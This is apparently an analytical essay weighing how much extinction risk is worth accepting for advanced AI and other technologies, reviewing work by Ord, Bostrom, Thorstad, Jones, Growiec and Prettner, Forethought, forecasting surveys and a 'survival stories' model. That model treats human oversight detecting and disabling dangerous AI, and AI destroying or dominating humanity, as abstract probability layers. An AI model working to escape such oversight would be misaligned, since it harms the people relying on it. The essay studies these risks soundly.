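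The answer depends on what ends humanity's history. If the end comes on a fixed date, as it would if the sun destroyed the Earth, humanity skips one year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final quality, which may be much higher. If progress itself causes the end, for instance through an invention that soon kills everyone, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity lives through the same history with one year missing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

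If humanity's final year would be ten times as good as the present one, advancing progress is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. Ord doesn't estimate that chance. He notes that natural extinction risk is low, so progress can't reduce it by much, while progress seems to be creating larger risks. He suggests speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. This awkwardly implies that if progress as a whole turned out to be harmful and some of it was good, the rest would be worse than the average.

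One formula covers both Ord's loss and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's gain. Let *v* be the value of the present year, *h* its hazard, and *V* the expected value of everything after it if humanity survives the year. Without the leap, the future is worth *v* + (1 − *h*)*V*. If the hazard belongs to the present level of technology, leaping over the year avoids it and leaves *V*, so the gain is *hV* − *v*. At a hazard of 0.1%, the leap is worthwhile if the rest of the future is worth more than a thousand years like this one. If every later year were as good and as dangerous as the present, *V* would equal exactly a thousand such years and the gain would be zero. But if the risk comes from inventions that humanity will make anyway, the leap doesn't avoid it, and the gain is −*v*, the loss Ord describes.

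His argument is about the timing of progress. Someone could accept all of it and still oppose a permanent halt because they think progress is better than stasis.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives a reason to fear the inventions themselves in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back. His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A nuclear bomb actually needs materials that are very hard to obtain, but nobody knew this until physicists had done the research.

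The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a weapon of mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. If each of a thousand inventions had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball, humanity would have a 37% chance of drawing none, the same as its chance of surviving a thousand years at a risk of 0.1% a year.

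The hypothesis doesn't imply that humanity should stop inventing. Bostrom regards a general halt as unrealistic and very costly, and considers slowing particular technologies, extremely effective policing and stronger global governance. The last two would let humanity survive a black ball, but he recognises that they could also make it easier to establish a lasting tyranny, which is one route to permanent stagnation.

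His definition of devastation is also much weaker than existential catastrophe. The death of 15% of the world's population would count, and humanity would probably recover from that. Anyone estimating the probability of technological catastrophe for a list of scenarios therefore has to multiply the probability of a black ball by the chance that humanity never recovers.

One possible reply is that knowledge does no damage until someone uses it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* suggests that a civilisation might safely know how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI if it never built them, which would justify tying risk to production instead of ideas. This works for technologies that need large factories or rare materials, which a government can control, but not for Bostrom's example, in which people lack only the recipe.

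The mathematician John von Neumann was more resigned. He thought that prohibiting technology would go against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and that people would have to adapt as they went. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that his intuition may not apply today, since spending several years developing safer technologies first could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

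The models of growth lead to another answer. Ceasing to draw from the urn makes humanity safe only if the technologies already drawn are harmless, and nuclear weapons are not. Some later technologies may also protect people from earlier ones, as vaccines do. But this answer supports further drawing only if the danger from each new technology eventually shrinks. If that danger stays the same, catastrophe is certain whether humanity continues drawing or stops.

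### High risk and the time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the current period. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high need this hypothesis, because otherwise reducing the risk is worth surprisingly little.

He starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and humanity's future is worth

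*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose every century carries the same existential risk *r*, and surviving a century is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then four centuries at a risk of 20%, and 999 at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the future after it, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even eliminating it is worth no more than one century, because the risk returns in the next.

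Reducing existential risk is worth far less if the risk is high, as pessimists believe, even if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about five million times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.02% per century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%. If every century is equally valuable and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five ninths of one century's value.

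The time of perils hypothesis changes these results. The table, from Thorstad's calculations, gives the value, measured in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. It assumes a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
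| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The perilous period has to be short, and the time after it has to be almost completely safe. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death over one weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend a lot on surviving, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Background risk also reduces the value of work on any single hazard. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable case assumes that humanity will otherwise last a million years, and the money saves a year of life for about 13 cents. The cost is $50 if total existential risk is 20% a century, and $250 if the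 spending lowers the biological risk only in the present century.

Thorstad doubts the time of perils hypothesis. Pessimists think risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and future technologies will be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would happen. If nations became fully united, for example, each would count the deaths of foreigners as well as those of its own citizens. A country with 5% of the world's population would then consider preventing extinction at most twenty times as important as it does now, and he thinks pessimists need a much larger change.

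He considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has three objections. The 2019 model makes consumption the source of risk, while pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave others to pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model answers his criticism. It answers the first objection, because technology now raises the hazard directly, but not the other two, because it still assumes that spending on safety works and that a single planner chooses how much to spend.

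Thorstad also treats a high present risk as recurring every century, but some of it may be transition risk. Ord estimates that AI accounts for a large part of this century's risk, and a humanity that had introduced superintelligence safely would not have to introduce it again. A safe superintelligence might also manage the other risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility but leaves it aside as too complicated for his paper. This is a serious omission because AI is the reason for much of the pessimism.

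A pessimist also doesn't have to be confident that the perils will end to place a high value on reducing risk. Someone who gives the best case in the table a 10% probability, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, should still value cutting this century's risk by a tenth at about 16 centuries. To bring that value below one century, Thorstad would have to persuade them that the best case has a probability of less than about 0.6%.

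The same arithmetic applies to the choice between stagnation and a dangerous technology. If humanity stagnates at a risk of 20% a century, it can expect to survive four more centuries. If a technology would permanently cut the risk to 0.1%, humanity could expect 999 centuries if it survived the transition. If that technology were the only way out of stagnation, it would be worth accepting at any transition risk below 99.6%. If it would cut the risk only to 10%, humanity could expect nine centuries after the transition, and the limit would be 56%. Both limits assume that a century of stagnation is as good as a century after the technology arrives.

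## Putting values on the outcomes

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to accept a dangerous technology. The highest risk worth accepting depends on how much better success would be than going without the technology. That comparison involves moral judgements about whose lives count, how much extra wealth is worth to people who already have plenty, and whether welfare in the distant future counts for less.

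### Existing people and possible people

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observes that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people in the part of the universe that humanity can reach, and that every year of delay means some of those people never live. He nevertheless concludes that standard utilitarians, who want total welfare to be as large as possible, should maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space rather than hurry to do so.

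Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of settling space and, if it succeeds, would flourish until a fixed date a billion years from now. Each year of delay would lose a billionth of that future's value, so raising the chance to 81% would be worth a delay of about 12 million years.

An impersonal valuation counts a possible future life as fully as one already being lived, while a person-affecting valuation counts only people who already exist. In Bostrom's timing model, about 2.5% of existing people die in each year of delay. The share of potential value lost in a year of waiting is therefore 25 million times as large under the person-affecting valuation as under the impersonal one.

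The best waiting times differ by much less than that. If the risk from the technology starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, that model gives a wait of 8 months. Under the impersonal valuation, with no background risk, the wait would be about 160 years. By then the risk from the technology would be about one in a hundred million, so waiting longer would gain almost nothing. A background hazard of 0.1% a year cuts the wait to the 30 years that Binder's rule gave earlier. For someone who counts future people, the main drawback of waiting is therefore the danger of extinction in the meantime, and the lives lost to delay hardly matter by comparison.

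Existing people have reason to care about safety too, since a catastrophe would kill them. In 2003, Bostrom thought that person-affecting utilitarians should accept a modified version of his conclusion, and that some views combining utilitarian and other considerations would lead to a similar conclusion.

The person-affecting view, on which Bostrom's 97% limit rests, appeals to people who think that someone who never exists cannot be deprived of anything. But its strict form has the unpleasant consequence that a technology would count as good if it gave everyone now alive another century and then made life miserable for everyone born later. A milder form also counts future people who will exist whichever option people choose. That adds few people here, because a worldwide launch or ban would soon change which couples meet and which children they have.

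### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's models measure success mainly in years of life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with wealth instead. Each year that humanity runs an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors keep their final level of consumption forever. Humanity only has to choose *T*, the number of years' worth of AI growth to accept. If *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year of life with consumption *c*, and death has a utility of zero, the best *T* maximises

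e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the utility of surviving. Population size and the discount rate would multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best *T*. In this model, people who count future generations and people who don't should make the same choice, because nobody dies while waiting and every generation that could gain also risks losing everything.

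The next step is to compare the gain and the loss from one more year of AI growth. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Mathematically it is *u*(*c*) divided by *c* times the marginal utility of consumption. One more year of AI growth raises consumption by a proportion *g*, and it costs a life worth *v* with probability *δ*. Humanity should therefore continue as long as

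*v* < *g*/*δ*

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. *v* rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less. If AI growth (*g*) is 10% a year and the extinction risk (*δ*) is 1% a year, *g*/*δ* is 10, and humanity should stop when *v* reaches 10.

| Risk aversion | Rise in consumption | Years of AI growth | Total extinction risk |
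|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, *v* rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, so people have to become 55 times richer before it rises by 4. At a risk aversion of 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, with today's consumption set to 1, so it rises by 4, from 6 to 10, when consumption grows by 57%.

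If the extinction risk is 2% a year, *g*/*δ* is only 5. The value of a year of life is already higher than that, so humanity should not start in any of the three cases. Starting becomes wrong when the yearly risk reaches 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%, whatever the degree of risk aversion. Jones says he made up the risks of 1% and 2%, which fall on either side of this threshold.

Logarithmic utility also has the strange implication that humanity should accept more total risk when the technology is safer. If the yearly risk fell to 0.5%, humanity should run the technology for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%. At a risk aversion of 2, the same improvement raises the accepted risk only from about 4% to 5%.

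Under this rule, how much risk people should accept depends on how much they consume. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of 2.5 and would want to start at any yearly risk below 4%. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble. Whose *v* a government should use is then a political question.

### The exception for longer lives

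Jones's second model is a single choice between using AI and not using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, everyone may die at once, but if they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting if the ordinary death rate is unchanged and if it is halved.

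| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 2, Americans are already at six sevenths of it, so even infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Ordinary growth would bring them closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen (the 7.1% in the table). Jones told Stanford GSB (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is nearly true at this level of risk aversion but far from true under logarithmic utility.

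Longer lives have no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year in addition to the 1% death rate, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. For this gain alone, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 25%, which is why the limits in the third column stay above 25% even at high risk aversion.

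Jones then gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate until population growth exceeds it, which makes the net rate −0.45% a year before counting deaths. At a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Part of the reason is that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones argues that the result doesn't depend on this. If the same number of people were born each year but lived twice as long, the population would double, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

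All of these limits assume that the death rate would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 50 years, the risk worth accepting for longer lives alone falls from 25% to about 16%. With the lower discount rate, it falls from 91% to about 22%. So the people who care most about the future have the most reason to ask whether longer lives would come later without AI.

The figures above come from the 2023 working paper. Jones published a later version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and has since summarised it as showing that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, so the published version keeps the exception.

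### Paying to make the technology safer

That summary appears in a paper about a different decision. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks what share of GDP to spend on reducing the danger. United States agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

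In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people who are already alive. Including an equal number of future people raises the best share to 29.5%.

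These inputs are guesses, so Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with random values, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. When he counted only living people, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. If the extinction risk in the main case were 0.1%, for example, the best share would be zero.

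The choice between the two valuations matters less for safety spending than for the launch date. A modest concern for future people lengthened the best wait in Bostrom's model from 8 months to 11 years, but it less than doubles the best level of spending in Jones's main case. Existing people die during a wait, whereas spending only reduces their consumption, so spending a lot on safety is worthwhile for them even if they care about nobody else.

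### What a social planner would tolerate

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask what extinction risk a benevolent social planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. If AI doesn't take control of the economy, growth continues at 1.75% a year. If it does, growth could be 5% to 40% a year, but a misaligned AI would kill everyone.

With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would tolerate a 45% chance of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility. At a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) At a risk aversion of 2, the limit is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than the limits Jones finds.

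Much of this caution comes from how they measure consumption. They set utility to zero at the subsistence level, and the figures in their table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones's American data suggest 6. Redoing their calculation with a value of 6 raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, so their very low limits are poor evidence of what people would accept. Their broader conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, has better support, since Jones, using the ordinary value of life, also finds that large spending is worthwhile.

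### What discounting does

Discounting gives welfare less weight the later it occurs. At 3% a year, a year of good life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as one today, and an endless future of equally good years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years. Population growth counteracts discounting if we add up everyone's welfare. With population growth of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate has the same effect as a 2% rate with a constant population.

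Growiec and Prettner's results show that discounting affects an immediate danger differently from a distant one. The table assumes 30% growth. Its middle columns give the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would tolerate. The last two columns give the shortest time before extinction at which the planner would still accept AI, assuming that AI is certain to cause extinction eventually.

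| Discount rate | Immediate risk, logarithmic utility | Immediate risk, risk aversion 1.5 | Years before extinction, logarithmic utility | Years before extinction, risk aversion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 267 | 3,567 |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 85 | 613 |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 42 | 196 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 30 | 118 |

A more patient planner always wants extinction to come later, because the years it would destroy count for more. Whether patience also makes the planner accept more immediate risk depends on risk aversion. Under logarithmic utility, the advantage of faster growth keeps widening, so a patient planner gives it more weight and tolerates more risk. At a risk aversion of 1.5, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so a patient planner sees little benefit in getting there early and tolerates less risk. Growiec and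 Prettner write that more patient populations would accept a higher immediate risk, but their figures support this only when risk aversion is low.

A high discount rate can also remove most of the difference between counting all future people and counting only the living. For someone who counts all future people but discounts their welfare at 3% a year, each year of delay reduces the value of a successful launch by about 3%. For someone who counts only the living, the reduction is 2.5%, so both should want an early launch.

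It therefore matters what the discount rate represents. It can reasonably allow for the chance that humanity won't survive, but a calculation that already includes a hazard rate would then count that chance twice. Discounting welfare merely because it comes later is harder to defend. At 3% a year, one death today would matter as much as about 20 deaths a century from now, or more than three million deaths five centuries from now.

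### Are futures either saved or lost?

Many of the calculations in earlier sections give every successful future the same value. Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, relies on a similar assumption. He has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought calls the claim that futures divide this way "Dichotomy" and argues that it is probably false.

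Its main example is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control and lack of diversity would make the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government. To see what the rule misses, let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the government, and let *K*₀ and *K*₁ be the average values of the future if humanity avoids it. Creating the government changes expected value by

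(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the benefit of a safer world, 0.01 × 1. The second is the change in the quality of the future, 1 × (−0.05). The total is −0.04, so the government does more harm than good, but under Maxipok, only the first term counts.

Defenders of Maxipok can give several reasons to think the second term is usually negligible. Bostrom, for example, has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve over time until they approached the best possible course. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care.

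Another defence is that value has an upper limit that any decent civilisation would nearly reach. A hundred billion people living free and happy lives seems close to as good as things could get, and few would risk it for something better at odds of a thousand to one. This limit resembles the ceiling in Jones's model, but it applies to a whole civilisation instead of one person's consumption. Forethought objects that suffering seems to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and making one less bad could matter more than preventing extinction.

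The opposite view also supports Dichotomy. If the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary use, every future that misses it is worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this premise but notes that different groups might divide up space. If groups that used resources in the best way controlled 30% of space, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, which is well short of the best outcome but far from worthless.

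The most serious reply is that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. The world government example assumes that its 5% loss lasts forever. If the loss might instead disappear soon, the government is worth creating as long as the chance of a permanent loss is below 20% (1% divided by 5%).

Forethought answers that advanced AI could make institutions permanent, because it could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check that its goals had not changed. Forethought also considers a lasting lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. That alone doesn't put the chance of lock-in above 20%, since someone might think both unlikely. But the relevant chance is that this government would last once it exists, and a government strong enough to stop every terrorist might well be strong enough to stay in power.

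Maxipok is therefore a reasonable shortcut when an action changes the chance of survival and little else. A worldwide halt to a major technology is unlikely to meet that condition, because enforcing it could change who holds power for a long time.

### How intermediate outcomes move the threshold

The earlier formula for the highest acceptable technological risk gave success a value of 1 whether it came now or later. Let *K*₁ now be the average value of the futures in which humanity accepts the technology and survives, and *K*₂ the average value of success after a refusal. As before, *y* is the extinction risk after refusing, *g* is the chance that a surviving humanity succeeds later, and *s* is the value of stagnation. Accepting the technology is better when its extinction risk is below

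1 − (1 − *y*)(*gK*₂ + (1 − *g*)*s*)/*K*₁

In every row of the table, *y* is 2%, *g* is 50% and *s* is 0.1, so only the values of the successful futures change.

| Success now (*K*₁) | Success later (*K*₂) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |

An average of 0.6 could mean an equal chance of a perfect future and a disappointing one worth 0.2. If a disappointing future is equally likely now and later, it hardly affects the threshold, as the second row shows. It matters when waiting changes how likely it is. Forethought suggests that international agreements could delay advanced AI and give people more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. If that raised the value of later success to 0.8, the acceptable risk would fall from 43% to 27%. The last row could describe a halt that only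 an authoritarian government could enforce and that left its institutions in place afterwards.

An action can fail this test even if it carries no risk of extinction. If success now were worth 0.5 and later success were worth 1, refusing would have an expected value of about 0.54. Refusing would then be better even if the technology were certain not to kill anyone.

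## Estimating the probabilities and checking whether the answer holds

A threshold for accepting a dangerous technology is useful only to someone who can judge whether the real risk is above or below it. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so every published estimate rests on judgement rather than a count of past cases. The estimates also describe different events, which makes them easy to misuse.

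### What the published estimates describe

Ord's 2020 estimates, which McAleese used to compare the risks of haste and delay, are one philosopher's opinion, and Ord thought each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even this surprisingly precise. That margin of error puts the risk from AI anywhere between about 3% and 30%. In the earlier example, the highest acceptable risk was 6% when a refusal was 95% likely to be temporary, so Ord's range is wide enough to support either building the AI or refusing to. His figure also allows for the chance that nobody builds such an AI this century, so the risk from building it would be higher.

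In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular hazards, and the others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

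| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: a tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% |
| Any cause | 17% | 9% |

Ord considers AI a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. The two views are compatible, because a nuclear war could kill 800 million people and still leave billions to rebuild. Using the superforecasters' 4% estimate for nuclear war as the chance that it destroys humanity's future would greatly exaggerate the danger of waiting.

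In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same kind of question to a panel of AI experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of this size by 2100 if it could match or surpass the best humans by 2030, and a 2% chance if it was still only a capable assistant in 2030. With rapid progress, the estimated chance of such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again about 5% for other causes.

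So these experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to protect people much from other hazards this century, although that protection is one of the main reasons for continuing to develop AI. The inference is rough, because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, and a world where progress happens to be slow may differ from one where governments have stopped it.

Some surveys produce much higher figures because they ask about smaller disasters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A cyberattack that caused such a loss would be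 terrible, but avoiding one would hardly justify permanent stagnation.

Recent work on pandemics and nuclear war also uses lower thresholds. In the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. In the institute's 2024 study of nuclear risk, the median expert gave a 5% chance that a nuclear war would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. To turn any of these figures into an estimate of existential risk, one must again guess the chance that humanity never recovers.

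None of these surveys asked about permanent stagnation. Ord's 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks includes lasting dystopias, but also nanotechnology, aliens and radical scientific experiments. A later project by the institute counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if the population stayed below a million, or world output below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years, so a comfortable plateau would not qualify. The chance that humanity eventually succeeds after refusing a technology therefore has the least evidence of any input, even though it had the largest effect on the highest acceptable risk.

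### How far to trust them

That later project, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussion.

Track records don't show which group to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. People who had predicted these well were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than people who had predicted them badly. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching a gold-medal standard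 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Someone can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about its danger, but the two are connected, since the 2026 panel thought rapid progress made a catastrophe from AI five times as likely.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In a companion survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of small probabilities.

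*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they can rely only on their judgement. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a tiny risk, but that count covers only present systems, while people's fears are about future ones.

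These criticisms are a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. But a government that ignores every estimate must still allow or forbid the technology, and in doing so it implicitly judges whether the risk is above or below the threshold. It is better to state that judgement openly so that others can challenge it.

### Estimating by survival stories

Breaking a large question into smaller ones can at least show where people disagree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which gives four main possibilities:

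- technical plateau, in which the science is too hard for anyone to build such systems;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research;
- alignment, in which powerful systems have goals that stop them from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

"Destroy" here includes causing a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or AI becoming so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Each of the four stories has to hold for a few thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues find serious problems with all of them. For example, a ban has to end a race that no single competitor can stop, and oversight has to work almost perfectly even as AI grows more powerful.

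They treat the stories as layers of protection. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The table gives their five illustrative sets of opinions. The last column is their result, and the three before it are calculated from the same figures.

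| Chance that each layer works (technical plateau, ban, alignment, oversight) | Science too hard | Lasting ban | Powerful AI, humanity survives | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 19% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 10% | 18% | 50% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 5% | 28.5% | 19% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 9% | 15% | 65.6% |

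Multiplying makes moderate disagreements very large. Someone who gives each layer a 10% chance of working thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as someone who gives each layer 90%. (For a person who puts every layer between 5% and 25%, the chance of destruction is between 32% and 81%. The paper has 24% for the lower figure, which is a slip.)

A lasting ban counts as survival in this method, but it could also be permanent stagnation. If advanced AI is the only route to a flourishing future, as *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues, a technical plateau is stagnation too. A low probability of destruction by AI can then come with a low probability of success. The optimist in the first row, who thinks destruction almost impossible, would give humanity only a 1% chance of success, while the person in the third row, who thinks destruction about two thousand times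 as likely, gives it a 50% chance.

Expert forecasts offer a rough check on the probability of the two plateaus. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree artificial general intelligence exists. The term here means affordable AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That leaves about 20% for both plateaus together, although AI at that level might still be too weak to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that if the plateaus have an 80% chance, alignment and oversight need at least a 75% chance between them to keep the risk of destruction below 5%. If the plateaus have a 20% chance, alignment and oversight need about 94%.

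The number of layers also affects the result, as the number of threats did in *Universal Doomsday*. A fifth layer at 50% would cut the 6.25% in half. The AI researcher Erik Jenner, commenting on a model that multiplied survey answers about successive steps towards catastrophe, noted that many people give figures near 50% because anything else feels overconfident. Long chains of such answers always produce a low probability. Jenner expected a model with many separate routes to catastrophe to raise the probability instead.

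The overall probability of destruction is the wrong quantity for making a decision, because it already includes a guess about what people will do. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability given a particular strategy may be more relevant. In the third row, the 21.6% includes a 20% chance of a ban if the science allows powerful AI. With no chance of a ban, the risk would be 27% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6), and with a ban certain to hold, it would be zero. A government deciding whether to support a ban needs to know how far its support would move the risk between those two figures.

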